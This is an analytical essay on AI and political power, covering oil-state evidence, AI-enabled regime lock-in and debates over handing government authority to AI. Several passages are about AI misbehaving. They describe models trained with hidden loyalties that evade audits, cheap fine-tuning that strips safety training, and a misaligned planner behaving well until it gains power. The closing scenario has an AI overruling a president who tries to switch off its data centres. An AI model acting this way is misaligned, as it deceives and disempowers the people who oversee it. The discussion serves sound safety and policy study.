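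Pensioners are a problem for this theory. Most have stopped working and hardly any serve in the army, but politicians in most democracies try hard not to offend them because they vote. A right can evidently outlast the need that helped to create it. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, human officials count their votes, and human police obey the governments they elect.

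*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment could bring down banks or put parties that restrict AI in power, and either could slow the technology. That would give people more time to respond, although a country that slowed down alone would still have to worry about its rivals.

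### Evidence from oil states

States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of the theory, because a government that sells oil needs less from its taxpayers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that their rulers used the money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

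Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil differ from countries without it in ways that are hard to measure. They followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the oil profits until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. They found that from about 1980, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. There is much less evidence that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships.

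The economist Jonathan Weigel tested the link between tax and political participation directly. In 2016 the provincial government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Residents of those neighbourhoods became about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. The effect is modest, but because the choice was random, other differences between neighbourhoods are unlikely to explain it.

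Norway, the usual counter-example, was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found its first large oil field in 1969. *Margin Play* (2026), a study of oil policy in Brazil, follows earlier research in attributing the difference between Norway and Nigeria to institutions that existed before the oil money or grew alongside it. It also cites Roland Hodler and colleagues, who studied 3,800 districts in sub-Saharan Africa and found that stronger institutions increase the benefits of natural resources. If AI income works the same way, a country should settle who controls that income before it becomes large.

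But Norway is a weaker counter-example than it looks, because its oil fund pays for only about a quarter of public spending. The government still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work. Even the Shah of Iran needed people to pump his oil. When oil workers went on strike in late 1978, exports collapsed, and he left the country within weeks. A state that ran on AI might not need workers at all. *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026) describes how an oil boom draws workers out of manufacturing and into the oil industry, whereas an AI boom could leave them with no industry to move to.

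The comparison with oil may be too pessimistic in another respect. A government can guard a few oil fields and ports and collect nearly all the income from them, but AI profits could go to thousands of companies and millions of shareholders. Central planning would remove that difference by sending AI profits through one authority.

Oil states can look after their citizens. Kuwait provides its citizens with free health care and education and employs most of them, and for decades it had one of the most assertive parliaments in the Gulf. In May 2024 the emir suspended parliament for up to four years. Citizens kept their benefits but had no vote on the suspension. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similarly comfortable population with little say in the milder version of their scenario.

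### How a regime could last

Bad governments have so far been temporary. Francisco Franco thought he had left Spain's future "tied up, well tied up", but after his death in 1975 the successor he had chosen, King Juan Carlos, helped bring in democracy. Romania's army deserted Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989. The Soviet Communist Party spent decades promoting loyal men and then chose Gorbachev, whose reforms ended its rule. AI might remove the deaths, defections and gradual changes of mind that ended these regimes, which would make lock-in possible, meaning a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer change.

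In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI could keep a regime in power for a very long time. An AI system doesn't die of old age, and its operators can restore it from a stored copy if its goals begin to drift. If AI systems staff the police and the army, and their developers have aligned them with the regime, nobody able to overthrow the regime would want to.

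Copying is also an easy way to protect against accidents. The regime could store its goals in several places and restore all the copies to the majority version every year. If each copy had a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, a single copy would probably become corrupted within a century. If the copies failed independently, a majority of five would be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years, and a majority of fifteen about once in 1.7 trillion years.

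Exact copies of a text don't settle what it means in a situation its writers never imagined, as with the ban on vehicles in the park. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could also store an AI system that understood the founders' values, restart it in its original state whenever a new question came up, and follow its answer. They conclude that such institutions could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

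Those numbers hold only if developers can align AI systems reliably, which nobody knows how to do yet, and if the regime is free of outside threats, either because it rules the whole world or because no rival could defeat it. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history, and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The report by Finnveden and colleagues is far more thorough, but it shows what might be technically feasible rather than what is likely. A planner that kept a bad government in place for even 100 years would still be a catastrophe, and that requires much less than a perfect copying system.

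### The case against dispersing power

Spreading power widely is also dangerous, as Bostrom described in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one may be black, meaning a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if people had been able to make them from sand and glass in a microwave oven. Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will eventually produce a technology so destructive that it will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and getting governments to cooperate.

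Ordinary policing might not be enough if anyone could make a virus that killed a million people. If one adult in ten million did so in a given year, six billion adults would carry out 600 attacks, and police who stopped 99 percent of them would still miss six. Bostrom considers a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch for signs of an attack. He doesn't recommend building such a system, and he accepts that it could help a tyrant, but he thinks a destructive enough technology might leave no other way to survive.

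Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, has a similar worry about current AI. He expects it to gain dangerous capabilities that nobody has anticipated, and thinks the consequences would be worse if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead.

Bostrom's argument supports strict control of particular technologies, such as the machines that make DNA, but not the planning of bread production or schools. It is therefore a better argument for Alexander's Night Watchman than for a planned society. Even the Night Watchman would seriously threaten freedom, because a system that can find a weapons laboratory in any garage can also be used to find any opposition meeting.

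Buterin (2026) thinks the people who want to hold such power for safety's sake trust themselves too much. *Contra Scott on SURA* attacks a proposal that Alexander calls "plan C", in which the companies most concerned with safety race to build very powerful AI before anyone else, then pause together, use their lead to make the AI safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. Buterin argues that this is equivalent to openly seeking to dominate the world, because both plans assume "we are the good guys". He wants people to act in ways that would still work if everyone did the same, and if every company believes it must win because the others are dangerous, they end up in a race.

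According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin doubts that companies' safety commitments would survive intense competition, or that rivals would cooperate once one had pulled ahead. His alternative includes public access to models, widely spread defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

Alexander replied that he would prefer a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, with a pause among the most safety-minded companies as his second choice. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him accepting that the companies might fail to agree. That makes plan C a last resort, but it doesn't address Buterin's point that the people racing would be judging their own trustworthiness. Buterin's alternative, however, protects people only if defences such as vaccines and secure software keep up with new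 weapons. He says he has only "medium confidence" in his essay.

### What each safeguard would stop

Most proposed safeguards deal mainly with people who misuse the system. They do less to prevent the system itself from taking power, or to address the risk of a state that no longer needs its citizens.

| Safeguard | A group seizing the state | The system taking control | A state that no longer needs people | In late 2026 |
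|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that refuse unlawful orders | Strong, unless plotters can retrain them | Weak | Weak | Some companies train models to do this |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Strong if the audits work | Partial | None | Mostly research |
| Shared control of models | Strong against a lone plotter | Partial | None | Inside some companies |
| Wide access | Prevents a monopoly | Partial, through rival systems | Partial | Open models, though not the strongest |
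| Separate AIs for each branch | Strong if they are really different | Partial | Weak | Branches mostly share the same few models |

Training AI systems to refuse illegitimate orders would replace the check provided by soldiers who refuse to fire. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to help anyone seize illegitimate power, including Anthropic itself. But whoever can retrain a model can remove its refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A plotter might also stay within the law by getting a friendly legislature to pass an emergency act. A system that resisted lawful orders because it judged them unjust would be Alexander's Kemalist AI, so the safer design is a system that stops work and informs the courts.

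Auditors check whether someone has hidden a loyalty in a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* warns that people can already train simple loyalties into open models without being caught by auditors who see only the models' answers. Lamerton and Roger did this in 2026 with Qwen models. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. Access to training data and a model's inner workings gives auditors more evidence, but results vary a lot with how the model was trained. Besides audits, Banerjee and Aarne recommend securing companies' computers, checking training data and monitoring models in use. They judge all four defences "significantly underdeveloped".

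An AI system can have a hidden preference that nobody intended. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* mentions a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. The model was evidently xAI's Grok, which looked up what Elon Musk had said. xAI described the behaviour as unintended, but if a national planner did the same, its users would want to know whether or not it was deliberate.

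Shared control means that no one person can run or change the system. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this by dividing a secret key among several holders. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. With more complicated curves, a country could require any five of seven holders to combine their points, perhaps including the courts, the opposition and the regions. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin wants to split models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a similar way.

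This protects the model best while it is locked. Once the holders have combined their shares and the planner is running, whoever controls the data centre may be able to copy it. Anthropic already requires two people to authorise access to its model weights, but both work for Anthropic, so the rule is better at stopping a thief than at stopping the company's own leaders.

Wide access prevents one group from having abilities that nobody else has. But it also creates the danger Bostrom describes, because a published model reaches the one person in ten million too. It also gives less equality than it seems to, since a newspaper with the planner's weights but only ten computers can't match a government with a million. Davidson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a company lets courts, legislators and other independent bodies use its strongest systems without publishing the weights. That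 would help them notice a plot without giving the same help to everyone who wants a weapon.

Giving the legislature, the courts and the executive separate AIs would extend the separation of powers to AI. The newsletter Policy Gradients warns that offices in every branch of the American government now use the same few models, so a small bias in one model could influence all three branches. To be independent, the systems would need different developers and training data, and the president should not be able to cancel the courts' AI contract. Even if the three systems checked each other perfectly, citizens could still become irrelevant to all of them.

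To guard against a seizure of power, a country would have to keep depending on people. It could keep human judges, election officials and a large share of human soldiers after machines could do those jobs better, so that carrying out an unlawful order would still require thousands of people to agree. Its courts would be slower and its army weaker, and countries that didn't do this might overtake it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they suggest measuring it, for example by tracking how much of the economy AI accounts for and how many major corporate decisions it makes. A government could also track the share of its revenue that comes from people's work and the number of people who would have to cooperate before it could arrest its opponents.

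## Deciding whether to hand over authority

A country that keeps human judges and officials after machines could do their jobs better will give its citizens worse service. Some will wait months for a hearing that could have taken minutes, and some will lose cases they should have won. Scott Alexander argues in *Against Against Handover* that the state is a service provider, so better service justifies automating it. If he is right, the people who want to keep humans in charge need to justify doing so.

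### The state as a service provider

Alexander's argument fits how people deal with most of government. Someone renewing a passport wants it to arrive on time and doesn't care whether a person or a program checks the photograph. If a machine may take over the passport office because it does the job better, it may take over the tax office for the same reason, and it is hard to name an office to which that reason wouldn't apply.

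The philosopher Joseph Raz developed a similar idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by relying on their own judgment. A patient has reason to avoid dangerous medicines but can't test them herself, so she does better to obey a regulator who can. A superintelligent regulator would have an even stronger claim to her obedience. But Raz limited this to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. A machine that picked better spouses than people pick for themselves would not gain the right to arrange marriages. His argument is therefore strong for letting a machine regulate medicines but much weaker for letting it decide what children learn about religion.

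The comparison with a business also fails because people can leave a bad phone company, but a state they are unhappy with will still tax them and can put them in prison. The state helps decide what counts as good service, so a bad planner could still report excellent results.

Alexander could reply that nobody chose their present government either. David Hume made this point in 1748, when he compared a citizen to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. This is a good reply to the objection that an AI government would be wrong simply because some people hadn't agreed to it. But citizens of a democracy have regular chances to replace the people who govern them, and an AI with the highest grade of authority would end those chances.

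AI might not improve public services much. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) argues that AI could make agencies more capable without making them more effective. If officials' incentives stay the same, AI may help them produce better-looking justifications for decisions they would have made anyway. This problem mostly applies to the lowest grade of authority, where officials use AI as an assistant. A planner that replaced the officials would be free of their incentives, but it would still be subject to the incentives of whoever trained it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI could free government from officials' incentives at all, and deny that human-level AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

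### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Even if the planner would serve people better, that might not entitle it to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund divides the case for rule by the wise into three claims: political questions have better and worse answers, some people know those answers better than others, and those people should therefore be in charge. He accepts the first two but rejects the third, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a woman who knows for certain that her neighbour is a thief still has no right to lock him in her cellar.

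Estlund thinks power over other people needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Rule by experts fails this test because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Even a group chosen for its education may share biases that nobody has noticed.

A superintelligence would weaken part of this objection. After enough correct forecasts, no sensible person would deny that it knew more about chemistry or economics than any human. But a perfect record in chemistry wouldn't show whether it gave the right weight to an old patient's last years, or whether it wanted what it said it wanted, so people could still reasonably doubt either one.

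The philosopher Jason Brennan argues against Estlund's position in *Against Democracy* (2016). Nobody would think a verdict should stand if the jury had ignored the evidence, and Brennan argues that people likewise have a right not to be governed by ignorant voters. This argument is serious when ignorance kills people. But it supports limits on voters' power, such as courts and independent central banks, more clearly than it supports a ruler nobody can remove, since that ruler might also turn out to be incompetent.

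In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher worries less that algorithms will make bad decisions than that they will make decisions people can't follow or take part in. They may use data that people don't know about, or methods that nobody could understand even with full access. He considers several remedies, including human review and technology that helps people understand the machines better, but doubts that any will be enough. His worry applies even to an AI planner that only advises, if officials can't tell why its advice is good.

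The philosopher Seth Lazar, who writes about what he calls "automatic authorities", separates questions about what power is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. The service argument addresses only the first. A planner could allocate flats well while giving tenants no reasons and no appeal, and while taking orders from a company that no voter had chosen. Governments can improve how power is used through better procedures, such as the appeals and reruns that would let a farmer check an AI judge's reasons, but technical progress cannot settle who should hold power.

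These objections are weakest where people already have no say. Someone living under a corrupt dictatorship would lose no self-government if an honest AI replaced the dictator, and might gain a functioning hospital. But the dictator would probably be the one who installed the AI and chose its objective.

### Self-government as a good in itself

Estlund asks who has the right to rule, while two essays from November 2026 argue that people lose something valuable when they stop ruling themselves, even if the new ruler is kind. In Teslo's description of the optimistic version of handover, people become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer choose. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement.

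Zhou refuses, writing "I do not consent." He argues that perfect alignment is impossible because no complex mind is fully aligned even with itself. Each person and each group is a coalition of competing wills. No settlement can satisfy all of them, so a permanent peace would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

Democracies, like all governments, have losers, but a party that loses an election can try again in four years. Zhou's argument is therefore strong against authority that nobody can take back and much weaker against a planner whose powers expire. He would probably dislike that too, because he wants people to improve themselves rather than have something else solve their problems.

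People sometimes put self-government above good government. Manuel Quezon, later president of the Philippines, said he would rather see his country run like hell by Filipinos than like heaven by Americans. Others have chosen the opposite. In 1995 about three quarters of those who voted in Bermuda rejected independence from Britain. But they did not give up the right to decide, because they kept their own parliament, which ran most of the island's affairs, and could hold another referendum whenever they liked.

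A referendum could show whether most people consent to a handover now, but not whether people will still consent later. Suppose 60 percent of voters choose permanent rule by a planner. Nobody could reverse that decision, including the 40 percent who opposed it and everyone born afterwards. After 60 years the youngest voters would be 78, and nearly everyone living under the planner would never have had a say. John Stuart Mill thought that a person could not be free to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A similar argument applies to a country that votes away its right to vote again. A government that wants real consent would have to ask people repeatedly and keep a working alternative to the planner so that they could say no.

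### What people say when asked

Williams says that handing over authority to AI is extremely unpopular with the general public. Surveys mostly support him, but people's answers depend heavily on what job the AI would do and whom it would replace.

Supporters of AI government often quote two surveys by IE University in Spain. In January 2019, its researchers asked about 2,500 people in eight European countries about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour, and in the Netherlands 43 percent were. Two years later, the researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Of the Europeans, 51 percent were in favour.

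Support didn't necessarily double in two years, because the second question combined two proposals, cutting the number of politicians and giving seats to a computer. People who only wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes. This may have mattered a lot in Italy, where 59 percent of people surveyed liked the idea. A few months earlier, about 70 percent of Italian voters had approved a plan that only cut parliament from 945 members to 600.

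Support in the 2021 survey varied widely by country. It was 75 percent in China and 66 percent in Spain, while 69 percent of the British and 60 percent of Americans were opposed. Chinese respondents were comparing the AI with a legislature they don't freely elect, and may have been careful about what they said. Distrust of politicians can't fully explain the differences, because the British deeply distrust theirs and still rejected the idea.

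The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various tasks. About 70 percent accepted some role for it in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but about 60 percent said it should have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. They held this view even though public trust in the government was low. In another Pew survey that September, only 17 percent of Americans said they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time.

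An experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, published in 2020, comes closest to comparing the grades of authority. They gave each of 572 people one of three descriptions of how the European Union makes decisions: politicians alone, politicians together with an AI system, or the AI alone. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the process and the results about equally good with politicians alone and with the combination, and they considered decisions by AI alone the least legitimate.

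| What people judged | Where and when | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helping to find benefit fraud | United States, 2025 | 5,023 | About 70 percent accept some role |
| AI and politicians deciding together | European Union policy, published 2020 | 572 | Process and results rated about as highly as with politicians alone |
| AI taking some seats in parliament | European countries in an 11-country survey, 2021 | 2,769 in all 11 countries | 51 percent in favour |
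| AI making important national decisions | Eight European countries, 2019 | About 2,500 | 25 percent in favour |
| AI deciding alone | European Union policy, published 2020 | 572 | Rated least legitimate |

In experiments published in 2021, Nicolas Spatola and Karl MacDorman found that people accepted artificial decision-makers in politics more readily when they considered their own leaders untrustworthy, disappointing or immoral. Such people may want almost any replacement. When the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse surveyed Americans in 1998, nearly a third agreed that government would run better if unelected experts made the decisions, and about as many said the same of successful business people. These figures make it less surprising that a quarter of Europeans were willing to accept AI decision-makers in 2019.

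A better survey would ask separately whether people want an AI to give advice, make revocable decisions or hold final authority. It would also offer other replacements for politicians, such as judges or a panel of randomly chosen citizens. If support for the AI disappeared once people could choose the panel, that would show they had wanted to get rid of politicians rather than be ruled by a machine. These surveys all predate the AI systems of late 2026, and opinions may have moved in either direction since.

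### How far a good record should count

People who distrust an AI system in principle may come to trust it because it works. Driverless cars are the usual example. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year, and found that its cars had been involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been. If an AI system could govern that much better than people, refusing to let it would lead to avoidable deaths.

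On November 11 of the same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix. The 82 percent figure is still a very good result, even though the company did the analysis itself, but these incidents show that a system can be much safer than people on average and still fail in a situation that most people would handle easily.

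The driving record is persuasive because driving has an outcome that anyone can count, it happens millions of times, and human drivers do the same job on the same roads. Some governing tasks have all three features, but many of the most important ones don't.

| Task | Countable outcome | Many repetitions | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing traffic lights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking benefit claims | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
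| Forecasting demand for hospital beds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Setting interest rates | Partly | About eight decisions a year | Yes, but not at the same time |
| Sentencing criminals | Reoffending, but not justice | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing what schools teach about history | No | No | Yes |
| Deciding whether to go to war | No | No | Only from history |

How often a decision is made affects how soon people can tell whether to trust a system with it. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes a disastrous mistake less than once in 1,000 decisions, people need to see about 3,000 decisions in a row without one. A benefits office could make that many in a day, but a country that builds ten large hospitals a year would need 300 years to build 3,000. Reaching that number of decisions about war would take far longer. An AI system could practise on simulated wars, but people would then have to trust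 that these were like real ones.

For the first three tasks in the table, a government could reasonably count a system's record as evidence and extend the system's authority step by step. It shouldn't treat success with traffic lights as evidence about sentencing, just as California didn't treat Waymo's record in cities as a reason to ignore what happened on freeways. A new version of the system needs an at least partly new record because it may fail in different ways.

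A long record under supervision at the middle grade of authority is good evidence of how a system behaves at that grade, but weaker evidence of what it would do if nobody could stop it. Unlike Waymo's cars, a capable planner would know that people were deciding whether to give it more power, and a misaligned one would have good reason to behave well until they did.

California's response is as useful a precedent as Waymo's safety record. The state withdrew one of the company's permissions and left the others in place. A week later the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and people who needed the freeway could drive themselves. Few governments could withdraw a planner's authority with so little disruption.

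### The argument that handover is inevitable

Even people who find all of this convincing may think it makes no difference. If delegating to AI makes companies and countries more productive, the ones that delegate most will overtake those that keep people in charge, and those people will eventually have nothing left to control.

Gaps between countries could open quickly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander imagines that AI lets the American economy grow by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of America's economy to China's would be nine times what it was at the start, and America could easily crush China. Those growth rates are far beyond anything in history, but a smaller difference would produce the same gap over a longer time.

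An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" applied the argument to organisations in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that betting on the future of machines has been the best predictor of success for decades. He said organisations end up bringing that future about faster and "giving more of oneself to it", whatever their original goals. In another post Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo said that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

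The competitive pressure to hand over authority is real, but this account overstates its effect, because competition rewards delegation only when it works. Delegating quickly did not help Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in driverless cars. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis.

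Competition also puts more pressure on some parts of a state than on others. An army that reacts in hours will lose to one that reacts in seconds, and a company that does its research without automation may fall behind one that automates it. But a country won't be conquered because it has human judges or lets parents help choose the history curriculum. Slow courts and clumsy city planning do cost money, and those costs could add up over decades. Still, the inevitability argument is much stronger for automated weapons and laboratories than for a fully planned society.

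Countries can also agree not to compete, though such agreements are fragile. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections. Arms control has worked better where each side could count the other's missiles.

Dean Ball, one of the three best-known critics of handover inside the field, says that the consensus rests on a shared intuition, which leaves room to reject it. The OpenAI team he belongs to is supposed to work out the alternative. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) gives the team's main question as how to restructure a free society so that it preserves "individual rights and agency". It opens with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers", limits that exist only on paper, can hold back power. Ball is right to worry about this, but so far he has not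 offered a plan.

Boaz Barak has more of a plan, in which aligned AI systems use their lead to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, Barak also believes that on the present course people will fail at this and quickly lose control. Jan Leike has disavowed the consensus, but this doesn't reduce the pressure from competitors.

Mowshowitz concludes that every alternative to handover is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He is persuasive about the weaknesses of the other plans, but a ban on building it would have to survive indefinitely under the same competition that he thinks would destroy them. If countries could hold to a permanent ban, they could probably also hold to a rule that keeps people in charge of courts and armies. Mowshowitz's best reply would be that a ban is easier to check, because inspectors can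 find a giant data centre more easily than they can find out who really makes a ministry's decisions.

### How AI 2040 would stage a handover

The most detailed proposal for a deliberate handover is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It accepts part of the inevitability argument. According to the summary in Axios' *First look* (2026), people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story by six researchers about how this might go. They recommend the course it describes, called Plan A, but don't expect it to happen. They forecast that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and that the race to build it would end in extinction or leave a tiny group in control of the world.

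In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Each declares its AI computing centres and lets the other inspect them, and companies have to publish their research methods but not their models. After a pause, the two countries together raise the level of AI capability they permit. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and put enormous numbers of them to work on alignment. People don't yet trust these systems, so they keep them in guarded data centres, where AI from other companies and countries watches everything the systems do.

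Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed author, describes a later handover of what he calls the sovereignty layer of government. It happens around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are fully aligned. People keep the policy layer, so the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. But an AI controls the nuclear missiles, and it refuses to launch them if someone attempting a coup orders it to.

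| Stage | What AI does | Who has the final say | What people could still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 to early 2030s | Works under a limit on its abilities | Governments | Nearly everything |
| Mid-2030s | Does research at the level of top experts, under guard | Governments | Most of it, by shutting down or destroying the data centres |
| From about 2040 | Controls nuclear weapons and blocks coups | AI on those matters, people on ordinary policy | Ordinary policy |

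This is close to Alexander's Night Watchman, with the highest grade of authority over a narrow range of decisions. It also happens before superintelligence, since the systems that receive the missiles are roughly as able as top human experts. Alexander says the step to superintelligence needs stronger proof and could take until 2100. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* supports this order. It recommends deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed to take over safety research and strategy, presumably because people can check weaker systems more easily. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* finds a similar threshold in the scenario's supplementary material, but calls the reasons for stopping there "pretty fuzzy".

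The evidence for handing over authority is the weakest part of the plan. According to Redwood Research, the systems must not be scheming against people, and they must be good enough at aligning their successors, buying time and making strategic decisions. Alexander writes that in the best case, researchers would replace present AI with a more mathematical kind and prove that it was aligned. Nobody knows how to do that now. In the discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors tells a critic he thinks people should mostly hand off to the AIs at that point. He concedes that making them competent enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

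Inspectors could count chips fairly reliably, and Alexander reports an estimate that they would find 98.5 percent of them. Judging whether an AI system is aligned would be much harder, and by 2040 both governments would have spent a decade waiting for the answer to be yes. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives its main worry as a harmful design getting past all the safeguards. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. Soares would rather stop completely, though he calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen.

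The plan is also under time pressure. A hidden project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips might produce something dangerous after a little more than a decade, and the deal could collapse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind the plan, and his colleagues reject a complete halt partly because they think even a well-run one might collapse within about ten years. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo argues that roughly a decade of slower, more open development would give researchers time to solve alignment. If the work takes longer than that while the deal gets weaker every year, governments will be tempted to accept evidence in 2040 that they would have rejected in 2035. Mowshowitz writes that he, the researcher Richard Ngo and Kokotajlo's team would all prefer a slower handover than the one in the story.

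The plan includes unusually careful measures to keep things reversible until the handover. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival's army could reach them quickly. If the deal breaks down, each side destroys its own machines before the other can seize them, an arrangement named "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that a race that restarted with the data centres intact would go much faster. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, accepts that building them makes sense only if the destruction and inspections work and secret projects are a real danger. Others doubt that the plan is politically feasible. One critic Mowshowitz quotes can't imagine Canadian voters welcoming thousands of Chinese data centres on the ground that their country is a soft target.

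Very little of this protection remains after the handover. People could still change taxes, schools and hospitals, which is most of what governments do. But they could take back the missiles only if the AI agreed, so the plan relies on the AI being aligned enough to agree when it should. There would also be disputes over where the border between the two layers lies. Suppose a newly elected president wants to switch off a third of the data centres, or to train a second AI as a check on the first. She would call that ordinary policy, but the AI might consider it the first step of a coup, and the AI would have the final say.
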